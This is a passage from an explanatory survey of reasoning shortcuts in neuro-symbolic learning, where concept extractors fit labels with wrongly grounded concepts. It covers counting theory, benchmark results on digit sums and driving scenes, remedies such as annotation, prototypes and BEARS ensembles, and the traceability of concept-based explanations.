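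Swapping and merging are both reasoning shortcuts. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) first defined the term formally. A reasoning shortcut is a concept extractor that gives the correct training labels the highest probability any extractor could, but whose concepts differ from the true ones. The probability condition excludes ordinary mistakes, such as those of an undertrained network that misses some pedestrians but will improve with more training or more examples. A network with a reasoning shortcut already has the best possible score, so more training of the same kind doesn't help.

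Plain neural networks also take shortcuts. An image classifier may rely on a watermark, or on text printed at the edge of an X-ray, because it correlates with the right answer in the training data. The usual cause is biased training data. Reasoning shortcuts can also come from biased data, but the swap in the driving example would persist even with a perfect data set that contained every kind of scene.

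### Counting the wrong groundings

For a given rule and data set, we can count the shortcuts. Let g be the true combination of concepts in an image, such as "red light, no pedestrian". A grounding is then a function α that gives the reported combination α(g) for each true one. Let β be the function that turns a combination into a label according to K. A grounding fits the training data if β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination that occurs there, because the labels then come out right. The correct grounding always fits, so

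number of shortcuts = Σ_α 1{β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data} − 1

where the sum runs over all the groundings that the network can learn and the term in braces equals 1 for those that fit.

The sum is easy to work out if the training data contain every combination and the network can learn any grounding. Suppose M combinations lead to the same label. The extractor can map each of them to any of the M without changing the label, which gives M^M possibilities. Multiplying these numbers for all the labels gives the total.

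In the driving example, only one combination leads to "go", which gives 1 possibility. Three combinations lead to "stop", which gives 3^3 = 27. The number of shortcuts is therefore 1 × 27 − 1 = 26. Some are milder than the swap. With one of them, the system is wrong only when a red light and a pedestrian appear together, and it then reports only the red light.

The number of shortcuts grows quickly with the number of hazards. If the car also had to stop for a third hazard, such as an obstacle, seven of the eight combinations would lead to "stop", and there would be 7^7 − 1 = 823,542 shortcuts. With five hazards there would be about 1.7 × 10^46.

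The exclusive-or (XOR) of two bits is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, so 01 and 10 have the label 1, while 00 and 11 have the label 0. A network that reads the bits together can interpret each of these four inputs as either of the two combinations with the same label. This allows 2^4 = 16 mappings, of which one is correct and 15 are shortcuts. If the network has to read each bit separately, it can choose only what to report for a 0 and what to report for a 1. Reporting the same value for both would lose information that the label depends on, so the network must either read both bits correctly or flip both, which leaves only one shortcut.

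Some rules allow no shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues compare "C1 or C2" with the rule Y = 2C1 + C2, whose label runs from 0 to 3. Each of the four labels comes from exactly one combination of concepts, so the number of shortcuts is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 − 1 = 0. A network that gets every label right under this rule must also get both concepts right. For the car, the equivalent would be replacing "stop" with three labels: "stop for a light", "stop for a pedestrian" and "stop for both".

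### Four causes

The formula for the number of shortcuts has four parts that can differ between systems, and Marconato et al. (2023) identify these parts as the causes of reasoning shortcuts.

The knowledge K determines β. The more combinations K sends to the same label, the more groundings fit. This can happen even when K contains no mistakes. For example, the rule about red lights and pedestrians is correct but still allows 26 shortcuts.

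Training labels restrict a grounding only on the combinations that appear in the data. Suppose the driving data never show a red light and a pedestrian together. Each of the other two "stop" combinations still has three possible reports, but this one now has four because no training label restricts it. That makes 3 × 3 × 4 − 1 = 35 shortcuts instead of 26. The nine new ones report neither hazard when both are present, so the car would fail to stop the first time it encountered both.

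A few well-chosen examples can remove a lot of ambiguity. Marconato and colleagues illustrate this with pairs of handwritten digits labelled with their sum. If the only training examples are 2 + 3 = 5 and 4 + 5 = 9, a network can read the 2 as 4, the 3 as 1, the 4 as 3 and the 5 as 6, and still get both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 forces the network to read the 5 correctly, and therefore the 4. Adding 3 + 5 = 8 then does the same for the 3, and therefore the 2.

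The training objective determines which concept errors training penalizes. If the objective scores only the label, the extractor can report two different digits as the same one without penalty, as long as the label is still correct. Requiring it to redraw the image from the reported concepts as well would penalize this merger, since it couldn't redraw both a 2 and a 5 from the report "4". That requirement would not penalize a clean swap, which keeps the two concepts distinct.

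The network's flexibility determines which groundings are available. In the XOR example, reading each bit separately removed 14 of the 15 shortcuts. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) supports this with experiments on variants of the handwritten-digit tasks. Tying each network output to exactly one logical fact, instead of passing on a spread of probabilities, significantly reduced both the shortcuts that came from the constraints and those that came from biased data.

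*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) shows how these causes interact. It considers three bits and a network in which each reported bit depends on a single true bit, though not necessarily its own. With every combination in the training data, 6 groundings fit the rule "all three bits are 1" and 24 fit the three-bit version of XOR, including the correct grounding in each case. The 6 are the ways of assigning three names to three bits. With a single training example, the number for XOR rises to 192. For "all three bits are 1", it rises to 48 if the example satisfies the rule and to 336 if it doesn't, because a negative answer rules out few groundings.

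The choice of neuro-symbolic method is not one of the four causes. DeepProbLog, the semantic loss, Logic Tensor Networks and abductive learning handle uncertain concepts differently, but they all give the same label when the extractor outputs one definite combination of concepts. A grounding that always does this therefore fits the data under all of these methods or none of them. Replacing a penalty with a constraint layer can make a system compliant, but it does not improve the system's grounding.

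### What the theory proves

The central result, proved by Marconato and colleagues, is that more data may never be enough to identify the correct concepts. Suppose two combinations of concepts lead to the same label. An extractor that reports the second combination wherever the first is true, but is otherwise correct, leads to the same labels as the correct extractor. No number of labelled images can distinguish the two, a problem statisticians call non-identifiability.

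The proof assumes that the true concepts contain everything needed to determine the label, that K is correct, and that the network is flexible enough to learn any function from images to concepts. The counting formula also assumes that each image shows one definite combination of concepts and that each combination leads to exactly one label. An image of a blurred figure that might be a pedestrian violates the first of these two additional assumptions.

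The formula counts only definite shortcuts, but an extractor can also blend several groundings, for example by giving some probability to each. For the methods based on probability, a count of zero means that no blended shortcuts exist either. Under the same assumptions, if the count is zero, a system that fits the labels perfectly has learned the correct concepts.

A 2024 theorem by Yang and colleagues, restated by Marconato and colleagues, uses the average number of concept combinations that a label rules out. Whenever this average is below its maximum, some extractor has zero label error and unlimited concept error. The average reaches its maximum when every label leaves only one combination. In the driving example, which has four combinations, the maximum is 3. "Go" rules out three combinations and "stop" rules out one, so if half the images have each label, the average is 2 and such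 an extractor exists.

The concept error can be unlimited because the theorem defines it as the negative logarithm of the probability that the extractor gives to the true combination. If that probability is 0.001, the error is about 6.9, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Even then, the share of images with wrong concepts can't exceed 100%. The theorem proves that such an extractor exists, but not that training would produce it.

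Under stricter conditions, label error does limit concept error. Wang, Tsamoura and Roth proved this in 2023 for inputs that split into k parts of the same kind, such as k digits, with a single network reading each part separately. They require that when all the parts of an input are equal, different values give different labels. Sums of two digits meet this condition because 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and so on up to 9 + 9 are all different. If the network read every 3 as an 8, it would label a pair of 3s 16 instead of 6, so the mistake would show up as a label error. XOR fails the condition because 00 and 11 both give 0, so a network can read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 and still get every label right.

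Where the condition holds, the concept error is at most a constant times the k-th root of the label error. For two digits (k = 2), a label error of 1 in 10,000 limits the concept error to about 1 in 100, so the concepts can be much worse than the labels. The result also requires that the family of networks include one that makes no mistakes and not be too complex. A street scene doesn't meet the conditions, because different kinds of things appear together in a single image, and nobody can cut it in advance into a part with the traffic light and a part with the pedestrian.

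### Symmetries in the rules

In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) study which features of a set of rules create the ambiguity, treating the rules as a puzzle that may have more than one solution. In their example, a network has to assign the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 to four kinds of image, using each value once. The first and fourth values must add up to 3, as must the second and third. One pair must therefore be 0 and 3, and the other 1 and 2. There are two ways to choose which pair is which and two ways to order each pair, so eight assignments satisfy the rules, but only one is correct.

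Many of these solutions differ by a swap of two values, so a simple test is to check that no swap turns one solution into another. The researchers prove that passing this test is necessary for rules to be free of shortcuts, but not sufficient. For example, a rule might require each of three symbols to be one step after the previous one on a clock with the hours 0, 1 and 2. The solutions are 0-1-2, 1-2-0 and 2-0-1. Swapping two values in any of them breaks the rule, so the rule passes the test, but it still has shortcuts because rotating all the values together turns one solution into another. The analysis also focuses on groundings that keep every concept distinct, so its main results don't cover the merged grounding in the driving example.

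In *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, Xu (2026) corrects part of this analysis. Takemura and colleagues define a symmetry as a single relabelling applied to every concept. But many tasks mix concepts of different kinds, such as three colours and two materials, and no single relabelling makes sense for both. On one such task, adding dummy values to make the definition fit leaves 90.91% of solution pairs unexplained by any symmetry. Xu gives each concept its own relabelling, which reduces the figure to 0%.

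Xu also tested whether symmetries predict what trained networks do. The networks learned arithmetic on handwritten digits from the results alone, with ten training runs per task. In 94 cases a network misread the digits but still got the right result, and all 94 involved a product of zero. The theory predicts errors there because zero times any digit is zero, so the label doesn't determine the other digit. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 behaved like zero, all the errors moved to 7.

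The location of these errors is weak evidence about training, though, because if a network just misread digits occasionally, the mistakes that left the result intact would also cluster at zero. Xu calculates that chance misreadings at the networks' own error rates would produce 6.2 such cases per run, compared with the 9.4 observed, so about a third of the cases need another explanation. Another 12 results were ambiguous in theory in a way that the networks could have exploited, but none of them produced a shortcut, so experiments are needed to measure how often possible shortcuts actually occur.

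### How often trained networks take shortcuts

In their 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues first examined networks with almost perfect label scores, as the definition requires. They used two tasks, three-bit XOR and the sum of two handwritten digits, with every combination of concepts in the training data. For each method, they kept training new networks until 30 reached the required score, then counted how many of the 30 had learned a shortcut.

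| Method | XOR | Digit sums | Both tasks, each concept read separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 100% | 96.7% | 0% |
| Semantic loss | 100% | 82.9% | 0% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Networks with no restrictions usually learned shortcuts. This is plausible because three-bit XOR allows 65,535 shortcuts and only one correct grounding, so a network that learns an arbitrary solution that fits will almost certainly learn a wrong one. The last column shows how much the network's design matters when the task allows concepts to be read one at a time.

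Reading the digits separately was not enough when the training data omitted many combinations. In another task, the training set contained only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight with only even digits and eight with only odd ones. A network can then swap even and odd digits and still get the sums right, since 4 + 8 and 3 + 9 both make 12. The networks trained with the semantic loss got almost every sum right but misread almost every digit, with F1 scores of 99.3 out of 100 for the sums and 0.2 for the digits.

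The most realistic test used BDD-OIA, the collection of dashcam images on which the driving example is based. In the full task, the system uses 21 concepts to choose among four actions (move forward, stop, turn left, turn right). The researchers used DeepProbLog because it guarantees compliance with the rules, and compared training on labels alone with training on both labels and annotated concepts.

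| Training | F1 for actions | F1 for concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Labels and concept annotations | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Concepts learned from annotations alone | 64.8 | 60.3 |

The concept score of 39.4 is poor, but it should be compared with about 60, the score the same system reached when annotators had marked the concepts. Roughly 20 points of the shortfall come from the missing annotations, and the rest from the difficulty of the images and from flaws in the annotations, which were especially unreliable for left turns. The action scores are also well short of perfect, so these networks don't strictly meet the definition of a reasoning shortcut, and some of their errors are surely ordinary mistakes.

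The order of the rows is still worrying, because the system with the worst concepts chose actions best. In the driving example, right and wrong concepts score equally well in training, but here the wrong ones helped. The detailed results show how. For some actions, the network reported the same combination of concepts for every scene that called for that action, much like the merged extractor.

Bortolotti and colleagues extended the comparison to more tasks and to plain networks. Their benchmark suite, rsbench, includes the even-and-odd digit sums, the Kand-Logic task about patterns of coloured shapes, and SDD-OIA, which replaces the dashcam images with computer-generated traffic scenes. Each cell gives the F1 score for labels, then for concepts.

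| Task | DeepProbLog | Logic Tensor Networks | Plain network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even-and-odd digit sums | 94 / 6 | 66 / 5 | 57 / 7 |
| Kand-Logic | 87 / 25 | 77 / 35 | 72 / 33 |
| SDD-OIA | 80 / 49 | 82 / 46 | 93 / 44 |

The two neuro-symbolic methods do not have much better concept scores than the plain network, although they should if the rules taught the extractor what its concepts mean. The rules seem to have added little or nothing to the quality of the concepts. The comparison is a little unfair to the plain network. It has no named concepts, so the researchers had to look for traces of them in its internal activity, and they warn that their technique can miss some.

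On another task, XOR over four bits with a separate network reading each bit, DeepProbLog got 99% of the labels right but 51% of the bits, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers conclude that the networks had no inherent preference for the correct reading over the flipped one.

### Are these tasks artificial?

Researchers built many of these tasks to produce shortcuts, so high shortcut rates on them don't show how common the problem is elsewhere. Bortolotti and colleagues state openly that their suite consists of tasks that provably allow shortcuts, and the digit sums leave out most pairs to guarantee them. Marconato and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to gauge how often shortcuts occur in real applications.

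The ordinary digit-sum task, which includes all 100 pairs, doesn't have this defect. DeepProbLog introduced it years before anyone studied shortcuts systematically, and it became a standard test. But the rates of 83% to 100% arose when one network processed both digits together. The rate was zero when the network read each digit separately, which is the natural design for this task. Quoting the high figures as typical of neuro-symbolic systems without mentioning this difference would be misleading.

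A better reply to the sceptic is that safety rules usually connect many hazards to a few actions, which is the pattern that creates shortcuts. Xu found that one of the 21 concepts in BDD-OIA follows from four others, which leaves 20 independent concepts and about a million combinations. Four yes-or-no actions allow at most 16 different labels, so on average at least 65,000 combinations share each label. Even if most of these combinations could never occur on a road, the labels would still be far from determining the concepts. Nobody designed BDD-OIA to be ambiguous. Rules that gave every combination of hazards its own action would avoid the problem, but drivers could not use them.

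The experiments are narrower in scope than the theory. They train the extractor on labels, with few or no annotated concepts. A carmaker would more likely start from a detector already trained on annotated images to recognise pedestrians, and the figures above don't describe that case. They are most relevant to concepts that have no such detector, and for which annotating enough data to train one is too expensive.

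### When wrong concepts do no harm

Marconato and colleagues also argue that shortcuts don't make neuro-symbolic systems unusable. By definition, a shortcut leaves the labels as accurate as they would be with correct concepts, and it doesn't affect compliance either. A shortcut is therefore acceptable to someone who needs only correct and compliant decisions on the kind of data the system was trained on.

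A car that confuses pedestrians with red lights still stops for both. On familiar roads, its passengers would notice the confusion only if they read the explanation on the dashboard, which would give a red light as the reason when the car had stopped for a child. The confusion becomes dangerous if an engineer reuses the extractor with a rule that lets an ambulance pass red lights in an emergency.

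A system that scores 0.2 on digits and 99.3 on sums can therefore still add well, as long as it receives the same pairs of digits it trained on, but it would be useless for reading postcodes. How much the second premise matters depends on whether anyone relies on the concepts themselves, as designers do when they choose a neuro-symbolic system for its explanations or reusable parts.

Measuring label accuracy can't show whether the concepts are correct, because the correct extractor and the swapped one get the same score on every test set. Telling them apart requires at least some images annotated with what is on the road, and training on labels was meant to avoid that annotation.

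## Remedies for wrong grounding and what they cost

Several other checks can reveal a wrong grounding. The ones that take the least work examine the rules and the planned training data before training begins.

### Checking the rules before training

Two yes-or-no concepts allow 4^4 = 256 groundings, three allow about 16.8 million, and five allow about 10^48. The program countrss, part of the rsbench suite, estimates how many of these are shortcuts without listing them. Marconato and colleagues explain that it represents each grounding as a grid of zeros and ones, which records what each reported concept responds to. It expresses the condition that all training labels come out right as a logical formula about the grid. An approximate counter then estimates how many grids satisfy the formula, within a chosen margin and with a chosen probability.

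To keep the formula manageable, countrss assumes that each reported concept depends on only one true concept. Its estimate therefore leaves out the merged extractor from the driving example, whose "red light" output responds to both red lights and pedestrians.

Takemura and colleagues check whether any shortcut exists. Their program confirms that the intended grounding satisfies the rules, excludes it, and searches for another that also does. If it finds none, the rules have no shortcuts. The researchers prove that this problem is coNP-complete, which means that a shortcut is quick to verify once found, but no known method can quickly confirm in every case that there are none. The program still took only about half a second or less on each of eight benchmark tasks, although it stopped counting at 10,000 shortcuts.

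The certificate covers only groundings that keep every concept distinct. One of the tasks, MNIST-Half, uses the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and trains on four sums: 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. No shortcut exists if the network must read each digit as a different number. Without that requirement, it can read 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3, and still get the correct totals of 5 and 6 for the last two sums.

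When the program finds shortcuts, it can remove them by specifying what individual outputs mean. Each digit task needed one or two such additions. The BDD-OIA road scenes needed 21, one for every concept, so the whole vocabulary had to be defined by hand. For the computer-generated scenes of SDD-OIA, the program hadn't succeeded after 100 rounds. However, the researchers used only a few synthetic samples to represent the road tasks, and a full training set might leave fewer shortcuts to remove.

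### Checking a trained network

If some images have annotated concepts, researchers can measure how often the network reports those concepts correctly. They can also measure concept collapse, the share of possible concept combinations that the network never reports. The merged extractor reports only two of the four combinations, "neither" and "red light", so its collapse is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. The swapped extractor reports all four and has a collapse of 0, so the concepts can be wrong even when collapse is low.

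Collapse shows whether renaming could help. If a network has only shuffled its concepts, a few annotated images are enough to match each output with its proper name, but renaming can't separate two concepts that the network has merged.

Without annotations, engineers can train several networks to high label accuracy and compare their concepts. If the task has no shortcuts, networks that fit the labels perfectly must agree, so disagreement suggests that the task has shortcuts. Agreement is weaker evidence that it has none, because all the networks may have learned the same shortcut.

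### More labels, rules and tasks

The most direct remedy is to annotate concepts and add a training penalty when the network misreports them. In the 2023 experiments, this raised the concept score on BDD-OIA by about 21 points. But Marconato and colleagues warn that a flexible network can learn the annotated combinations of concepts and still misreport the others. In the worst case, annotators would have to cover every combination.

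Engineers can also change the encoded knowledge, for example by adding the rule that a red light and a green light never appear together. An extractor that reports pedestrians as red lights will then break the rule whenever a pedestrian stands near a green light, provided the training data include such scenes. This remedy requires no annotation, but someone has to identify the missing rule. It is not available in the digit tasks, because the rules of addition are fixed.

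Training on several tasks at once has a similar effect, because the same concepts must satisfy the rules of all of them. Suppose the car also trains on emergencies, signalled separately, in which it should go exactly when no pedestrian is present. The network must now detect pedestrians correctly, and it must still detect red lights correctly when there is no pedestrian. If both tasks cover all four kinds of scene, only three of the 26 shortcuts remain. In all three, the network gets the red light wrong only when a pedestrian is present. This remedy requires a set of emergency scenes with correct labels.

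Choosing a useful second task can be hard. Marconato and colleagues return to a network that trains only on 2 + 3 = 5 and 4 + 5 = 9. Also asking it which digit is larger excludes some wrong readings, but the network can still read 2 as 1 and 3 as 4. They recommend asking for the product as well as the sum, and state that only the correct reading then fits. However, exchanging 2 with 3 changes neither the sum nor the product. Asking for the sum, the product and which digit is larger would leave only the correct reading of all four digits.

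### Remedies that need no annotation

A reconstruction loss trains the system to rebuild its input from the concepts it predicts, which discourages it from merging distinct concepts. This requires a second network to do the rebuilding, and it is hardly practical for road scenes, because "pedestrian present" doesn't specify where the pedestrian is or what the street looks like.

Contrastive learning discourages mergers using fewer resources. It trains the network to predict the same concepts for altered copies of one image and different concepts for different images. The alterations must preserve the image's meaning. Rotation, for example, can turn a 6 into a 9. Entropy maximisation rewards the network for using all its concepts about equally often across a batch of images. Smoothing keeps the network from assigning too high a probability to any concept, but a network can meet this requirement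 by blending two wrong groundings.

All these methods change the training objective. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) tested two of them on the even-and-odd digit sums. They also tried annotating every image of a 4 or a 9. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for the digits.

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 5 |
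| Reconstruction | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| Entropy | 1 | 1 | 55 |
| Annotated 4s and 9s | 1 | 22 | 12 |
| Entropy and annotation | 96 | 31 | 98 |
| All three | 98 | 35 | 95 |

Entropy maximisation and annotation may work so much better together because they address different shortcuts. Takemura and colleagues found 35 shortcuts for this task, only one of which keeps all ten digits distinct. Entropy maximisation discourages the 34 that merge digits, and annotating a digit that the remaining shortcut misreads rules that one out. The combination still failed with the semantic loss, so a designer can't assume that a remedy that works with one method will work with another.

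### Reading each object separately

A designer can also restrict what the network can learn. In the ordinary digit-sum task, having the network read each digit separately reduced the shortcut rate to zero. A network that processes both images at once can swap the two digits without changing the sum, but it can't do this if it receives one digit at a time, because it has no access to the other.

This is easy with digits because the input is two images with one digit each. In BDD-OIA, all 21 concepts have to come from a single dashcam image. Someone would first have to draw a box around each traffic light and pedestrian, or use an object detector, and Marconato and colleagues note that the detector's mistakes then enter the training data. Boxes also don't help much when an object is absent, because the system has to search the entire image to establish that there is no pedestrian.

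The driving example would remain ambiguous even with perfect bounding boxes. A network that processes one box at a time can still classify every pedestrian as a red light, since either one means "stop". Processing objects separately prevents the network from mixing information from different objects, but the labels must still determine what each object is, which they don't in the even-and-odd sums.

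### One labelled example per concept

Andolfi and Giunchiglia's own remedy needs only a few annotated images. Their network turns each image into a point in a space with many dimensions. The average of the points for the labelled examples of a concept is that concept's prototype. The probability that a new image shows concept c depends on its distance from each prototype:

p(c | x) = exp(−d_c²) / Σ_c′ exp(−d_c′²)

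Here d_c is the distance to the prototype of c, and the sum runs over all alternatives. With two alternatives at squared distances of 1 and 3, the nearer one gets a probability of 0.37 / (0.37 + 0.05), or about 0.88.

The prototypes also change how the network learns from rules, which now mostly adjust the concepts that an image already resembles. In the paper's example, a picture of a dog lies close to the "dog" prototype and far from "shark". The correction from the semantic loss is about 2.0 for "dog" but only 0.0005 for "shark". In a standard network, both would be about 1.0.

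Andolfi and Giunchiglia prove that, under suitable conditions, labelling one example of a concept rules out as many shortcuts as labelling every image that contains it. The main condition is that images of the same concept lie closest to the same prototype. They compared DeepProbLog trained on labels alone with two methods that use the annotated images. One pretrained the extractor on them, adding altered copies in the first two tasks, and the other used prototypes. The scores are again F1 for concepts.

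| Task | Annotated images | Labels only | Training beforehand | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-and-odd digit sums | 10 | 4 | 55 | 96 |
| Kand-Logic | 9 | 25 | 91 | 94 |
| BDD-OIA | 126 | 8 | 5 | 16 |

On the digits, ten annotated images nearly solved the problem. On Kand-Logic, the task with coloured shapes, simply training on the annotated images beforehand did almost as well. On this task, the score with prototypes fell from 94 to 65 when one concept had no example, and to 42 when two had none.

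On the road scenes, by contrast, the concept score rose by only eight points, less than the variation between training runs, even though annotators supplied 126 × 21 = 2,646 yes-or-no answers. Collapse fell from 0.82 to 0.35, so the network used more of its vocabulary, but it still used most of it wrongly. The starting score of 8 is far below the 39.4 measured for DeepProbLog on the same dataset in the 2023 experiments, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

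A likely reason for the poor result is that whole street scenes don't group neatly by concept. Two images of a 7 look much alike, but two streets with pedestrians may differ in lighting, weather and much else. Marconato and colleagues list this need for separable groups as the method's main limitation. Of the ten remedies they compare, four, including prototypes and full concept annotation, failed to prevent all shortcuts on BDD-OIA. The other six had not been tested on it.

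*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) combines prototypes with a search through the concept combinations that fit a label. If the label is the sum 10, for example, nine pairs of digits fit, from 1 + 9 to 9 + 1. The program stores such combinations in advance and keeps several candidates for each training example. It scores them by how well the images match the prototypes, tries random changes that favour higher scores, and trains the network towards a weighted average of the candidates.

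With one labelled image per digit, this method read 96% of digits correctly on the even-and-odd sums, compared with 27% for an earlier version of the search without prototypes. On small Sudoku boards filled with handwritten digits, it reached 99% accuracy, compared with 32% for the earlier version. It performed about as well as prototypes combined with the semantic loss on the Sudoku boards and Kand-Logic, and it halved the training time on Sudoku. The researchers leave BDD-OIA to future work.

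Galván-López and colleagues also tested prototypes with the semantic loss on the even-and-odd sums. Digit accuracy averaged 85% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 17 points, whereas Andolfi and Giunchiglia had reported 98%, with a standard deviation of one point. Galván-López and colleagues attribute the spread to runs that collapsed into shortcuts. One labelled image per concept may therefore be enough in most training runs but not in all.

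### Connecting each output to one fact

Takemura and Inoue changed how the network's outputs connect to the rules by writing the logic program as a matrix in which each entry refers to one specific fact, such as "the first image is a 2 and the second is a 3". When a rule is broken, the correction then goes directly to the outputs responsible.

One of their tests withheld all labels for the digit 6. The network had to learn it from the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. A network trained with the semantic loss satisfied the rule by never reporting a 9 for a rotated image, and recognised none of the 6s. The matrix method recognised 92% of them, but only 42% in a second collection of handwritten digits.

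Another test started from the four sums of MNIST-Half and added more. With the original four, the matrix method classified 41% of the digits correctly. The shortcuts for this task would score about the same, since they get every 0 and 1 right and every 2, 3 and 4 wrong. Adding 0 + 2 = 2 removes all the shortcuts, because 0 is already certain, so the new sum determines 2 and therefore 3 and 4. Yet accuracy rose only to 68%, and reached 99.5% only after two more sums were added. Removing every shortcut evidently doesn't guarantee that training will find the correct grounding.

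NeurASP, a system from 2020, reached 97% with the first extra sum, so the new method isn't clearly better than its predecessors. DeepProbLog scored 0.2% throughout. It must have misread even the 0s, which the original sums determine, so it failed to learn the task rather than learning a shortcut.

### Letting a pretrained model supply the labels

Large models trained on images and text can recognise many things in a photograph, so a designer could use one to produce concept labels, such as whether each training image contains a pedestrian. This would remove most of the cost of annotation. Marconato and colleagues think it plausible that such models have learned good concepts for colours and shapes, because they were trained to match huge numbers of images with captions.

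They also cite studies from 2025 in which these models misidentified basic visual concepts, and warn that such mistakes could add a lot of noise to training. Marra and colleagues note that a system may inherit a pretrained model's errors along with its knowledge. Neither paper gives an error rate, and models have improved since 2025, so a designer would have to measure the rate on their own images.

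Small error rates add up when there are many concepts. If a model were wrong about each of the 21 road concepts 2% of the time, independently, only about 65% of the images (0.98^21) would have a fully correct description. Training can average out random mistakes like these, but systematic mistakes are more dangerous. If the model misses pedestrians in dark clothing at night, the extractor will learn to miss them too, and it will look accurate in any test that uses the same model's labels.

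People therefore still have to annotate a test set that includes difficult cases. If they check 300 images that each contain a pedestrian, and the model has found the pedestrian in every one, they can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of pedestrians in similar images. They need separate samples for night scenes and for every other concept that matters. Testing this way still takes much less work than annotating the whole training set, so pretrained labels are a reasonable choice for common objects.

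### Making the system uncertain

Some concepts may remain ambiguous after a designer has tried every practical remedy. In *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024), Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues propose that the system should then report low confidence in those concepts while staying confident about the others, without losing label accuracy or requiring expensive annotation. They found that existing systems are typically confident even about concepts they have got wrong.

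BEARS trains several extractors and averages their concept probabilities. Each extractor has to get the labels right, while an extra term in the loss pushes them towards different groundings. One might report both pedestrians and red lights as "red light", and another might report both as "pedestrian". For an image of a pedestrian, the average is then 0.5 for each concept, but the label is still "stop" with either extractor. If the extractors agree about green lights, confidence in that concept stays high.

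Averaging doesn't correct the concepts, but it can prevent a dangerous decision. In an emergency, the extractor that reports every pedestrian as a red light would let the car drive on. The average gives a 0.5 probability of a pedestrian, so a car programmed to proceed only if the road is at least 99% likely to be clear would stop.

Marconato and colleagues report that BEARS improved the confidence estimates of three neuro-symbolic methods on four datasets, including a driving task. People can also use the uncertainty estimates to decide which concepts to label first. The main drawback is having to train several extractors, though five to ten were enough in practice. The approach also depends on the extractors finding different shortcuts, because if they all make the same mistake, their average will be wrong with high confidence.

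Van Krieken and colleagues developed neurosymbolic diffusion models, which need only one extractor. The extractor starts with every concept hidden and reveals them over several steps, using those already revealed to predict the rest. If it first predicts "no red light" in an image labelled "stop", it can then predict "pedestrian" with certainty. Training includes a term that rewards uncertainty among the concepts. According to the survey by Marconato and colleagues, this method matches or improves on BEARS in how well its confidence reflects its accuracy and in concept accuracy on unfamiliar data.

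### The dispute over independence

Both methods avoid a simplification that many neuro-symbolic systems make. These systems treat the concepts as independent given the image and multiply their probabilities, as in the first calculation for the car. Exact reasoning then takes much less computation, but van Krieken and colleagues proved in 2025 that, for most sets of rules, the independence assumption prevents a system from representing its uncertainty about shortcuts.

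One example uses the exclusive-or of two handwritten bits, with a network that could be reading every bit correctly or flipping every bit. For an image of 1 and 0, a system that represented this uncertainty accurately would give a probability of one half to (1, 0) and one half to (0, 1). A system that treats the bits as independent cannot do this.

| Reported bits | Label | Honest uncertainty | Independent bits at 0.5 each |
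|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The honest system gives the label 1 a probability of 1, while the independent system gives it only one half. Training therefore pushes the independent system towards a confident reading, which may be wrong.

The car's rule allows slightly more uncertainty. If the extractor gives "red light" a probability of 1, it can give "pedestrian" a probability of 0.5 and the car will still be certain to stop. But if it gives both a probability of 0.5, the probability of stopping is only 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

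Marra and colleagues reply that independence is a modelling choice, not a requirement of neuro-symbolic AI. Several systems represent dependent concepts directly. DeepProbLog starts from independent random choices, but its rules can make concepts depend on a shared cause. For instance, a programmer could add a hidden coin toss that makes the system report a red light on heads and a pedestrian on tails. Each concept would then have a probability of 0.5, and the car would always stop.

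Marra and colleagues accept that the result applies to any system that treats its concepts as independent, but they object to reading it as a limit on the whole field. In practice, the choice depends on whether the extra work is acceptable, since dropping the independence assumption means training several extractors or using a more complicated model. Dropping it is also not enough on its own, because a confident shortcut fits the labels as well as a mixture that reflects the real uncertainty about the concepts. BEARS and the diffusion model therefore both add a term to the loss that rewards uncertainty.

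## Traceability: what an explanation made of concepts and rules shows

A car with wrongly grounded concepts can still make correct decisions, but anyone who reads its explanations will be misled. Advocates of neuro-symbolic AI rely heavily on these explanations. In *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) define traceability as the ability to log the exact chain of reasoning behind a decision in terms people understand, which they say turns a black box into a glass box. They contrast it with LIME and SHAP, popular tools that explain an ordinary network afterwards by fitting a simpler model to its behaviour around one prediction. The simpler model may not match what the network computed, whereas a neuro-symbolic system produces its explanation as part of the computation.

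In the driving example, a log entry might read "red light 0.9, pedestrian 0.2, rule K, stop". A reader would need separate evidence to determine whether the software went through these steps, whether there was a red light on the road, and what in the image made the network report one.

### Did the software take these steps?

If the inference layer applies K every time the car decides, the log is accurate on this point by design. An engineer can confirm this by setting the concept "red light" to 0. The probability of stopping falls from 0.92 to 1 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.2, so the decision depended on that concept.

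A network trained with the semantic loss offers no such assurance, because it doesn't use K after training. Its dashboard could show the same entry, but setting "red light" to 0 would leave "stop" unchanged. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, make the same point about networks that predict concepts only as an extra output.

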